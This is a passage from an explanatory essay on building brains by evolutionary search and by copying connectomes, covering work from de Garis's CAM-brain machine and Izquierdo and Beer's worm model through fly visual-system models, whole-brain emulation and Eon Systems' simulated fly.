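By then the project had ended. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's own account, which is one side of a bitter dispute. De Garis had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. It arrived in the summer of 2000, but the building had poor cooling and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. It worked properly after Starlab moved to a better building. But Starlab had not paid the full price, and the machine's designer eventually turned it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen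 the machine running for only about a month, and wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

When the project stopped, De Garis's group had a fast way to make modules but no tested plan for combining thousands of them. Faster hardware would have helped much more with the first problem than with the second. The failure on hardware from 2000 doesn't prove the method impossible, since a single modern graphics card could probably update as many cells per second as the whole machine. The unpaid bill isn't evidence about whether evolved modules can form a brain, either.

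Later work fits this reading, though only loosely. De Garis mentioned three other machines, in Japan, Europe and the United States, but knew of no progress on any of them, which he blamed on the loss of the designer's support. Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout (2003) turned to making networks by hand in *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*. A later project at ATR did build robots, but based their control systems on a psychological theory in which behaviour comes from building up and releasing tension. In 2008 de Garis received a four-year grant to build an artificial brain in China, again from evolved modules, and he retired two years later.

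### Evolving whole creatures

Simulated worlds avoid the problem of assembly because selection acts on a complete creature, so nobody has to specify what each part of its nervous system does. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved bodies and neural controllers together. A creature's genome was a set of rules for building jointed blocks, and each rule could also describe the neurons inside a block, so a repeated limb came with its own copy of the circuit. Sims scored the creatures on how well they swam, walked, jumped or followed a light. In a second experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and some evolved to push their opponent away from it.

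Sims's neurons were not much like real ones. Some could produce a regular wave by themselves, so the rhythm useful for swimming did not have to evolve. He also warned that creatures would evolve to exploit any error in the simulated physics, much as Thompson's circuit evolved to exploit the physics of its chip.

PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in the same year, comes closer to the claim. Its genomes specified the number of neurons in each group and how densely the groups connected, rather than listing individual connections. Hebbian learning then adjusted the connection strengths during a creature's life. The creatures saw a simple coloured view of their world and could move, turn, eat, fight and mate. Yaeger used a fitness function only until the population could sustain itself. The creatures came to forage, follow one another, and flee from attackers or fight back.

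PolyWorld also provided some evidence on whether selection keeps making brains more complex. In 2008 Yaeger, Virgil Griffith and Olaf Sporns compared normal runs with runs in which births and deaths happened at the same times but to randomly chosen creatures. Selection made neural activity more complex at first. Once the creatures were coping well, it held complexity roughly steady, apparently because more complex brains brought no further advantage in that world. Complexity in the random runs continued to drift upwards.

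Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, found a similar limit after removing the fitness function. Each agent sat on a grid of reacting chemicals, sensed nearby concentrations, and could move, secrete a chemical or do nothing. Offspring survived only if their genome did not take too many resources to maintain. Seven of the 12 runs continued to evolve, but in all seven the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off, as measured by how far records of it could be compressed.

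| World | Population | Length of run | Most complex behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | About 300 | About 100 generations, or a few hours on a parallel computer | Following a moving light; fighting over a cube |
| PolyWorld | Up to about 300 in later experiments | About 30,000 time steps in those experiments | Foraging, following, fleeing and fighting back |
| Sharma's agents | 512 | 10,000 generations | Choosing between three actions according to nearby chemicals |

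Sharma's system still steered evolution with two mechanisms. One adjusted the conditions for survival to keep 70 to 90% of the population viable, and the other brought back old genomes when variety fell. Neither favoured any particular behaviour, so the builder did not have to define intelligence, but more than 90% of runs failed without either of them.

Sharma then tried to get past this limit on complexity. The first attempt let agents change their surroundings chemically in 10 of 20 runs, each lasting 50,000 generations. In the other 10, the controls, agents were penalised for secreting chemicals but released none. Complexity did not grow in either group. Results were more promising in a test with four starting points, which replaced the genome with a small network that generates the agent's controller, as in HyperNEAT, and protected new designs, as in NEAT.

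In a later version, in which the environments also evolved, the network grew from about 52 units to 467. Sharma argues that the growth was useful because a run limited to 52 units soon stopped improving. But removing up to 80% of the large network's connections did little harm, which suggests that much of the added structure was redundant. Both results come from a single starting point. The larger network used its actions more evenly than the small one, scoring 0.301 against 0.073 on a measure of variety, but three actions used equally often would score about 1.1.

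The amount of searching doesn't explain the differences between these worlds. Each of Sharma's first runs had 512 agents for 10,000 generations, about 170 times as many candidates as one of Sims's runs, but produced much simpler behaviour. Sims's creatures had jointed bodies, realistic physics and sometimes an opponent, so their controllers had more to do.

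## Finding the missing parameters of a mapped nervous system

In simulated worlds like these, the search has to find the wiring as well as everything else. With a connectome, a builder can copy the wiring from an animal and search only for the parameters the map lacks. Researchers have tried this with a worm's steering circuit and part of a fly's visual system.

### What a connectome leaves out

To make a connectome, anatomists cut a nervous system into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. They can then count the synapses between any two neurons. They can often predict a neuron's transmitter, the chemical that carries its signal across the synapse.

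| Property | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Nearly complete, where the images are good |
| Number of synapses between two neurons | A count for each pair |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Often a prediction, based on the transmitter |
| Strength of a synapse | A rough guide at best, from its size and the number of contacts |
| Speed and electrical properties of each cell | Almost nothing |
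| Effects of experience, and of chemicals that spread outside synapses | Nothing |

Even the predictions about excitation can fail. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, can strengthen some of a circuit's connections and so determine which of several possible circuits is active.

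A search can propose values for all these unknowns, but more than one set of values may produce the same behaviour. A chain of three neurons is enough to show this. Suppose an input x reaches a middle neuron through a connection of strength w₁, and the middle neuron drives an output neuron through a connection of strength w₂. In the simplest model,

y = w₂ × w₁ × x

If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output y is six times the input. The same is true if w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 6, or for any other pair of strengths that multiply to 6. A search that scores only the output gives all these pairs the same score.

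The two networks differ on the inside. When x is 1, the middle neuron's activity is 2 in the network with strengths 2 and 3, and 1 in the network with strengths 1 and 6. If an experimenter adds 1 to the middle neuron's activity, the output rises by 3 in the first network and by 6 in the second. So an experimenter can find the right strengths by recording or stimulating the middle neuron, but not by watching behaviour alone.

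### Evolving a worm's steering circuit

The roundworm *C. elegans* crawls towards salt, which is released by the bacteria it eats. It swings its head from side to side as it moves and gradually turns towards the saltier side, a behaviour called klinotaxis. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) used an evolutionary algorithm to find out how the worm's known wiring could produce this behaviour.

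Izquierdo and Beer first had to choose a circuit. The paths from the main salt sensors to the motor neurons most likely to steer the worm run through 88% of its neurons, so they kept only the most direct paths and ignored connections made by a single contact. That left ten neurons: two salt sensors (the ASE cells), four cells in between (two AIY and two AIZ) and four motor neurons.

Nobody knew how strong these connections were, or even which ones excited the receiving neuron and which inhibited it. Each artificial genome therefore held 20 numbers, which set the strengths of the connections, the sensitivity of the neurons and the timing of the sensors. The model worm was a point moving at constant speed, and the motor neurons controlled how sharply it turned. Each candidate made 50 simulated trips of 500 seconds, starting 4.5 centimetres from the saltiest place, and scored higher the closer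 it stayed to that place on average. Each run of the search evolved a population of 60 candidates for 300 generations, and Izquierdo and Beer did 100 runs.

Seventeen runs failed to produce efficient steering, and 27 produced networks that steered very well. The score did not require klinotaxis, yet these 27 networks steered much like real worms, turning more sharply when the salt level differed more between the two sides. They also worked in a salt patch with a different shape from those used in the search.

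The 20 numbers varied widely among the successful networks, but some features were common to nearly all of them:

| Feature | Networks with it, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Turning decreases when salt rises and increases when salt falls | 27 |
| Both AIZ cells respond to rises and to falls | 27 |
| At least one AIY cell clearly distinguishes rises from falls | 25 |
| The electrical contact between the AIZ cells matters more than the one between the AIY cells | 24 |
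| Steering gets much worse if any one of the four motor neurons stops working | 18 |

The networks differed most in how they used the two AIY cells. In most, the two cells covered different ranges, but in some, one cell carried all the information about salt and the network could still steer without the other. Izquierdo and Beer suggested that biologists could kill one AIY cell at a time in real worms to see which arrangement the animal has. In *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) traced how information about salt moved through the same networks and found a consistent pattern even though the networks' parameters differed. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, later evolved a network with a more realistic salt sensor, and klinotaxis appeared again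 without any special reward for it.

These results are good evidence that evolutionary search can supply numbers that biologists can't yet measure. But Izquierdo and Beer could keep the search small because biologists had already killed particular cells and found that the ASE neurons detect salt and that the chosen motor neurons control the size of the worm's swings. Izquierdo and Beer also supplied the rhythm of the head swings as a ready-made wave. Without the earlier experiments, they would have had to include most of the nervous system, and the search would have had thousands of unknowns instead of 20.

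### Signals outside the wiring diagram

Randi and colleagues made it possible to test how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel. They genetically modified worms so that a pulse of light could activate a chosen neuron and active neurons would glow. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) had a reliable connection, direct or indirect.

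They then built a simulation from the connectome, using synapse counts for the strengths and gene activity to predict which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs with strong responses in the simulation did tend to have stronger responses in the worm. Overall, though, the agreement was poor. Randi and colleagues measured it with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

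A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even with its predictions rescaled to fit the measurements as well as possible.

Randi and colleagues tested whether the mismatch between the map and the measured responses arose because synapse counts are a bad guide to strength. They fitted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections directly to the responses, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. This is a more serious problem for a builder than unreliable synapse counts, because it suggests that even a search with access to detailed recordings would fail if it could adjust only the mapped synapses.

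The wiring predicts responses poorly partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on cells the neurons don't touch. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms in which most of this signalling doesn't work, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. The same kind of signal can reverse the effect of a synapse. A neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY, one of the cells in the steering circuit, but it excites AIY because it also releases a small protein-like molecule.

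The remaining mismatch may come from the simulation's simplified neurons or from the experiment. The worms could not move, were less active than normal ones, and often responded differently to the same stimulus. Still, the atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than anatomy-based models did, so it seems to capture something real that the wiring diagram lacks.

This makes it less likely that a real worm finds salt the way any one of Izquierdo and Beer's networks does, because neurons in those networks can influence each other only through mapped contacts. It doesn't affect how well the networks themselves find salt. A builder could add the missing signals to the model so that the search included them, but would have to know that they exist and roughly how they work, which is knowledge of component function.

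### Training a model of the fly's visual system

The most successful attempt to find the missing parameters of a connectome concerns the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built from the fly's wiring, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The circuit repeats in columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye, and the model has 721 columns.

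The voltage V of each model neuron follows a simple equation:

τ × (rate of change of V) = −V + V₀ + (light input) + Σ α × s × N × f(V′)

Here τ (tau) sets how slowly the neuron responds, and V₀ is its resting voltage. Only the light-sensing cells receive the light input. The sum covers all the neurons that send signals to this neuron, and V′ is the voltage of the sending neuron. The function f equals V′ when V′ is positive and zero otherwise. N is the number of synapses, taken from the map. The sign s is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and is inferred mostly from gene activity. The multiplier α (alpha) is the strength of a single synapse, which nobody had measured.

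Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of a type share the same τ and V₀, and that all connections from one type to another share the same α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are then exactly twice as strong as five. Such assumptions reduced the number of unknowns enormously:

| Assumption added | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
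| Every column has the same wiring, and cells of a type share their properties | 3 million |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 pairs of cell types that connect in the map can connect | 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The kind of facts that wiring rules contain account for the reduction to 55,000, and the detailed synapse counts account for the final reduction. But much of the total reduction comes from the almost crystal-like regularity of a fly's eye, which a builder can't count on in other parts of a brain.

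To find the 734 numbers, Lappalainen and colleagues used gradient descent to train the model to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from an animated film. A small network, the decoder, converted the simulated neurons' activity into these estimates. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. They trained 50 versions of the model without using recordings from flies, then compared the best ten with the results of 26 published experiments.

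#### How well the model matched real flies

Some cells in a fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists knew the preference of 32 cell types. The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in particular directions and that the cells feeding into them don't. One of their mistakes was that the modelled Tm4 cell responded to brief flashes in the opposite way to the real one.

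Lappalainen and colleagues then left out parts of the procedure to see what each contributed. Models with the full map but random values for the unknowns still accurately predicted the preferences for light and dark, so the score of 32 out of 32 is evidence about the wiring and the signs but little evidence about the training. These untrained models were poor at predicting which cells detect motion and in which direction, and training greatly improved those predictions.

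Less detailed maps gave worse predictions. Trained models that included only which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. A model with the individual connections but not the synapse counts could predict which cells were selective for direction, but not which direction they preferred. Models that grouped all the cells as excitatory, inhibitory or mixed, rather than by cell type, did about as badly as models with random values.

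These comparisons measure how well the models predicted the activity of a fly's neurons, so they don't show that detecting motion requires fly wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained ordinary image-processing networks, with 414,666 parameters and no fly anatomy, to estimate the lowest error a model could reach on the task.

#### Knowing the task

The fly results support the idea that builders don't need a theory of how a circuit works, since the model was built without specifying what any cell type was for. But Lappalainen and colleagues did need to know what the whole circuit was for, and they chose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that this part of the brain computes it. For most parts of a human brain, nobody could define the task so precisely. Scoring the whole animal's behaviour instead would bring back the problem of rewarding partial success.

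Gradient descent found the parameters here. Evolutionary search might also find all 734, but much more slowly. If all the parameters mattered equally, an evolution strategy would need to try at least 736 random directions to make as much progress as one exact gradient step. The models needed about 250,000 training steps, so the strategy would need at least 180 million directions, even without counting the decoder.

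#### Right and wrong answers with nearly the same score

The 50 trained models didn't all find the same solution. A T4c cell in a real fly responds to upward motion. The models fell into three groups, according to how this cell behaved:

| Behaviour of the T4c cell in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Responds to upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Responds to downward motion | 5.316 |
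| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The real solution had the lowest error, and models that did the task better generally had more realistic cells. But the difference in error between the correct direction and the opposite one was less than half a percent. The models with the wrong direction had also swapped the roles of Mi4 and Mi9, two cells that inhibit T4c, so one recording from a real T4c cell was enough to rule out those models and correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

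Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that training found realistic solutions because each neuron in the fly connects to few others, which leaves fewer ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, whose parameters they knew. They copied each network's wiring, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. So a map that includes even approximate strengths may be far more useful than one that shows only which neurons connect.

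### Many solutions in a lobster's stomach circuit

Long before the fly model, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how many different settings can produce the same output in a small circuit. They studied the crustacean pyloric circuit, which moves part of the stomach. Its neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, and biologists had already mapped its connections.

Their simplified model had three neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six strengths for each synapse, from nothing to strong enough to take over the receiving cell, and five or six versions of each neuron. Four of the synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, while the neurons came in 5, 5 and 6 versions. This gave

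5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits

and Prinz and colleagues simulated every one of them. About 20% produced bursts in the right order. They then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters, in which 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all had to fall within the normal range. The number that passed was 452,516, or 2.2%.

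The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from the weakest to the strongest, and the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Even among circuits whose rhythms were within 10% of each other on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the full range. The strengths still mattered, since about 98% of the combinations failed, but whether a particular strength worked depended on the rest of the circuit.

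Random guessing would find a working circuit after about 45 tries. Because so many settings work, the search is easy, but it is very unlikely to find the settings of a particular lobster. Evolutionary search also produces widely varying solutions. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of evolved pyloric circuits with closely matched rhythms, in which 7 of the 15 parameters still covered more than 94% of their allowed ranges.

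The simulations alone can't show whether real lobsters differ from each other this much, because they show which settings would work, not which ones animals have. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues re-examined the conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, in light of their own experiments and models. Prinz and colleagues cited measurements in which the number of ion channels of a given kind in the same neuron varied severalfold between animals, so at least some of the variety is real.

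Circuits with the same rhythm can also react differently when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and explains how disturbing a circuit can reveal them, much as adding activity to the middle neuron distinguishes the two chains above. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* analysed 100 different models of the pyloric circuit and found that the rhythm withstands changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. For this circuit, rough synaptic strengths might be enough, but a builder would need fairly good cell models, for which a connectome provides very little information.

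### How many recordings would settle the numbers?

If behaviour can't determine the missing parameters, recordings from some of the neurons might. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how many neurons must be recorded. Their full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, uses two simulated networks. A "teacher" network represents the real brain. A "student" network has the same connections but different values for the unknown properties of its cells and synapses, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's activity.

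Training the student only to do the teacher's task often failed to give its neurons the same activity as the teacher's. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons usually made the unrecorded neurons match too. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns it combines, and not on the size of the network. If the activity of each of a thousand neurons is a mixture of the same three patterns, their combined activity has three dimensions, and recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can reveal all three.

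This would help greatly with large brains if their activity has few dimensions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimated the dimensionality from recordings of worms, zebrafish and mice, and always found far fewer dimensions than neurons, with roughly 30 in *C. elegans*. But the estimates grew with the number of neurons recorded, so nobody knows the figure for a whole mouse brain or a human one. It may also depend on what the animal is doing, since activity during one simple task can have few dimensions even if the brain uses many more over a lifetime.

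The theory also assumes that the student has the right equations and lacks only the right parameter values. Randi and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't true of current worm models, because a model based on the mapped connections still matched thousands of measured responses poorly after being fitted to them. If a model leaves out a kind of signal, more recordings can't make up for it.

Researchers can infer some unknown parameters without recording each one separately. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) derives conditions under which a network's known responses imply that a particular synapse must exist, whatever the strengths of the other synapses, and predicts that many synapses in large networks will meet them. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes measuring the effects of connections directly, by stimulating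 neurons in a living fly and using the connectome to decide where to look. Its analysis suggests that the fly's brain works largely as small, independent groups of neurons. If so, researchers could fit the brain one group at a time, which would be much easier than fitting it all at once.

### Cortex models trained within measured wiring

No one has a complete connectome of a mammal's brain, so models of the cortex use measured statistics or partial maps. In a well-known 2022 paper, Guozhang Chen, Franz Scherr and Wolfgang Maass trained the connection strengths of a model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, and the model learned to do five visual tasks. The Allen Institute had built the model from data on cell types and how likely they are to connect. This is close to what the claim describes, since the builders used wiring rules and cell models but no account of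 what each group of cells does. As with the fly, however, the training used gradient descent rather than evolutionary search.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks whose starting connection strengths and layout came from the positions and connections of nearly 12,000 neurons in MICrONS, a detailed map of a small piece of mouse visual cortex. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without biological constraints. But networks with the overall wiring pattern of several species' brains have done no better on working-memory tasks than randomly wired ones.

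Realistic wiring may help more with prediction. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested how well models trained to reproduce recordings from mice could predict the effects of switching certain neurons on or off with light. Some biological features, such as realistic connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions.

### Some solution or the right one

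The fact that many networks produce the same behaviour doesn't matter if the goal is to build a machine that steers towards salt, because any of Izquierdo and Beer's 27 networks can do that. But predicting what a drug or an injury will do to a worm requires the network that works as the worm does, and good steering alone isn't enough to identify it.

A builder who only wants intelligence is closer to the first position. An artificial brain doesn't have to match any real one, so every additional solution makes a working design easier to find. Non-uniqueness therefore helps the boldest form of the claim.

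The advantage shrinks as the brain has to do more. Prinz and colleagues noted that far fewer of their circuits might pass if they also had to work under the neuromodulators a real lobster uses to change its rhythm. A circuit that supports perception, memory and planning in changing conditions would have to meet many more such requirements, and nobody knows how many solutions would be left. If there are still plenty, a builder can find one without measuring a real brain very closely, but if there are very few, the builder will need either a far more powerful search or many of the same measurements as someone trying to copy the animal.

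## Copying a whole brain without explaining it

Someone who copies an animal's brain needs that brain's particular settings but doesn't have to search for a design, because the brain already works. Whole-brain emulation, the fullest form of this approach, copies an entire brain into a computer.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers made the philosophical case for this in a 2010 paper on machines more intelligent than people. His argument has three premises:

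1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow laws and interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a catastrophe prevents it. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries.

The argument has no premise about what any circuit contributes to thought. If each model neuron responds as the real one does, and the connections are the same, the whole should behave like the original whether or not anyone can explain it. The argument therefore doesn't require knowing how the brain produces thought, but it depends heavily on knowing how each component works. The physicist Roger Penrose would reject it because he thinks brains use physics that no computer can reproduce. Few neuroscientists agree with him, and most of the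 practical doubt is about the second premise.

In 2008 Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published a technical roadmap for emulation. They argued that builders need a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, and that this is separate from knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Their plan has three steps, each requiring different knowledge.

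| Step | What the builder has to know |
|---|---|
| Scan the brain | Which structures and molecules affect a neuron's signals, so that the scan captures them |
| Turn the scan into a model | How each kind of neuron responds, how strongly each synapse acts, and how experience changes both |
| Run the model | How the senses drive neurons and how neurons move muscles, so that the brain has a body and surroundings |

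All of this is knowledge of components. To check the result, the builder also needs to know how the original animal behaves, but not how its brain produces that behaviour.

Good behaviour in a few tests doesn't show that a copy is faithful. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain why using the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means that works, whereas an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

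### How much detail a copy needs

Nobody knows how detailed the copy has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues list many things besides neurons and synapses that might be necessary, including hormones, glia (non-neuronal brain cells), and direct electrical contacts between neurons. They think only experiments can settle the question.

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. Most participants at their workshop expected the right level to be one of the three in this table, which gives the roadmap's estimates for running a human brain in real time.

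| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires and how strong each synapse is | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in each segment of a neuron's branches | 10²² |
| Metabolism | The same, plus the concentrations of chemicals in each segment | 10²⁵ |

The estimates differ by a factor of ten million because of the same uncertainty about neurons that made it hard to estimate the computation needed to replay evolution. But even the highest is a billion times lower than the 10³⁴ operations per second needed for the least demanding replay, because an emulation runs one brain and doesn't have to search for it.

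Work on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. Biologists published the worm's connectome in 1986, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has been building a simulated worm since 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation can move in basic ways but cannot reproduce the worm's ability to find food, follow temperatures or learn. Its simulated neurons drive its body but receive no feedback from it. Researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm used figures from other species. The real worm also uses at least 461 pairings of small signalling proteins and receptors, which a map of synapses does not show. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), responds to its surroundings and crawls in a realistic zigzag.

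Forty years after the map, nobody has emulated an animal with 300 neurons, which shows that the second step can take far longer than the first. It doesn't show that emulation is impossible, because for most of that time hardly anyone could measure what the missing parts do. Tools for activating chosen worm neurons with light date only from 2005.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Research on fruit flies has been more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain, using a connectome with about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same equation:

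T × (rate of change of v) = g − (v − v₀)

Here v is the neuron's voltage and v₀ is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds, and sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When another neuron sends a pulse, the input g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, upwards if the sending neuron is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory, and then fades within several milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and starts again from rest. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires if a pulse reaches it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

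Shiu and colleagues took the synapse counts from the map, the signs from predictions of each neuron's transmitter, and nearly all the other numbers from earlier studies. They adjusted only the 0.275, so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube (the proboscis), fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. Their model had one unknown number and no training, unlike the model of the fly's motion-detecting circuit, which had 734 unknown numbers and needed training on a task.

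To make a prediction, they activated some neurons in the model and watched which others fired, or silenced one neuron at a time to see whether MN9 fired more slowly. They compared the predictions with new and existing experiments that used light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies.

| What the model had to predict | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Whether ten cell types known to respond to sugar would do so | 10 of 10 |
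| Whether activating each of those ten would drive MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Whether silencing five types known to be necessary for feeding on sugar would clearly slow MN9 | 3 of 5 |
| Whether silencing each of 11 cell types would reduce feeding on water | 9 of 11 |
| Whether activating each of 106 cell types would extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |

Across all 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct. Eon Systems, a company that later used the model, gave a figure of 95% in an announcement that Human Progress reposted as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*. That matches the success rate for the 106 cell types alone, which is less informative than the overall rate because only 14 of those cell types extended the proboscis. Always guessing "no" would have been right 87% of the time. Without that test, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%.

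The model's best results were predictions that nobody would have made by looking at the map. Researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but couldn't stop it from firing when the sugar signal was strong. Real flies behaved the same way when Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons with light. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this.

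#### What the mistakes reveal about components

Some of the model's errors come from things it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by suppressing another inhibitory neuron. The model misses this effect because its neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to suppress. The model also predicted that a cell type called Usnea wasn't necessary for feeding on sugar, but it is. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene in Usnea alone that cells need to make signalling proteins, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced. Usnea may therefore work partly through chemicals that the wiring diagram doesn't show.

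Shiu and colleagues also tested their assumptions by changing them. Making every synapse 30% weaker or stronger lowered accuracy only to 85% or 88%. They had also assumed that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits neurons, although in flies it can either excite or inhibit them. When they made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. The model therefore depended more on whether synapses excite or inhibit than on their exact strength.

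This is the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram and very crude cell models can reproduce parts of a brain's behaviour. The evidence covers short routes from taste or touch to a simple movement. The model can't learn because its synapses never change, and it has no hunger or other internal states. Shiu and colleagues also needed earlier experiments to identify which neurons detect sugar and which move the proboscis. A copy of a whole animal would need that information for all its senses and muscles.

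### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. A video showed a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae when virtual dust settled on them, and then eating. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work as a combination of existing parts.

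| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The model by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | The connectome-based model of the motion-detecting circuit |
| Body with 87 joints | NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body |
| Leg movements | Controllers that came with NeuroMechFly, trained to imitate walking flies and slightly modified |
| Link from brain to body | A handful of neurons, with effects on the body that Eon set by hand |

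Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model and commands from the brain model to the body. The commands come from a few descending neurons, which carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, and from the motor neurons for the proboscis. Two descending neurons steer, another sets the walking speed and others start grooming. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in groups. Eon compares its method to using a car's steering wheel and pedals to predict where it will go, without simulating the engine.

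The comparison is fair, and it also shows how much the connectome contributed. The brain model can influence when the fly turns, grooms or eats. Separately trained controllers move the legs, and would produce realistic steps whatever brain gave the commands. Vision had little effect on the fly's behaviour, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative".

Outsiders have had trouble checking even how much the brain model contributes to the fly's behaviour. At the time of the announcement, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the code for the brain model was public, but that Eon had not released the code connecting it to the body, which was the new part. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes an attempt to replicate the demonstration. Its writer had hoped that the taste of sugar made the fly walk, but came to believe that the program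 directly stimulates a neuron that makes flies walk forwards. If so, the fly did not head for food on its own. This is one blogger's inference, and nobody can confirm it without the code. Eon warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

#### A worm's brain in a fly's body

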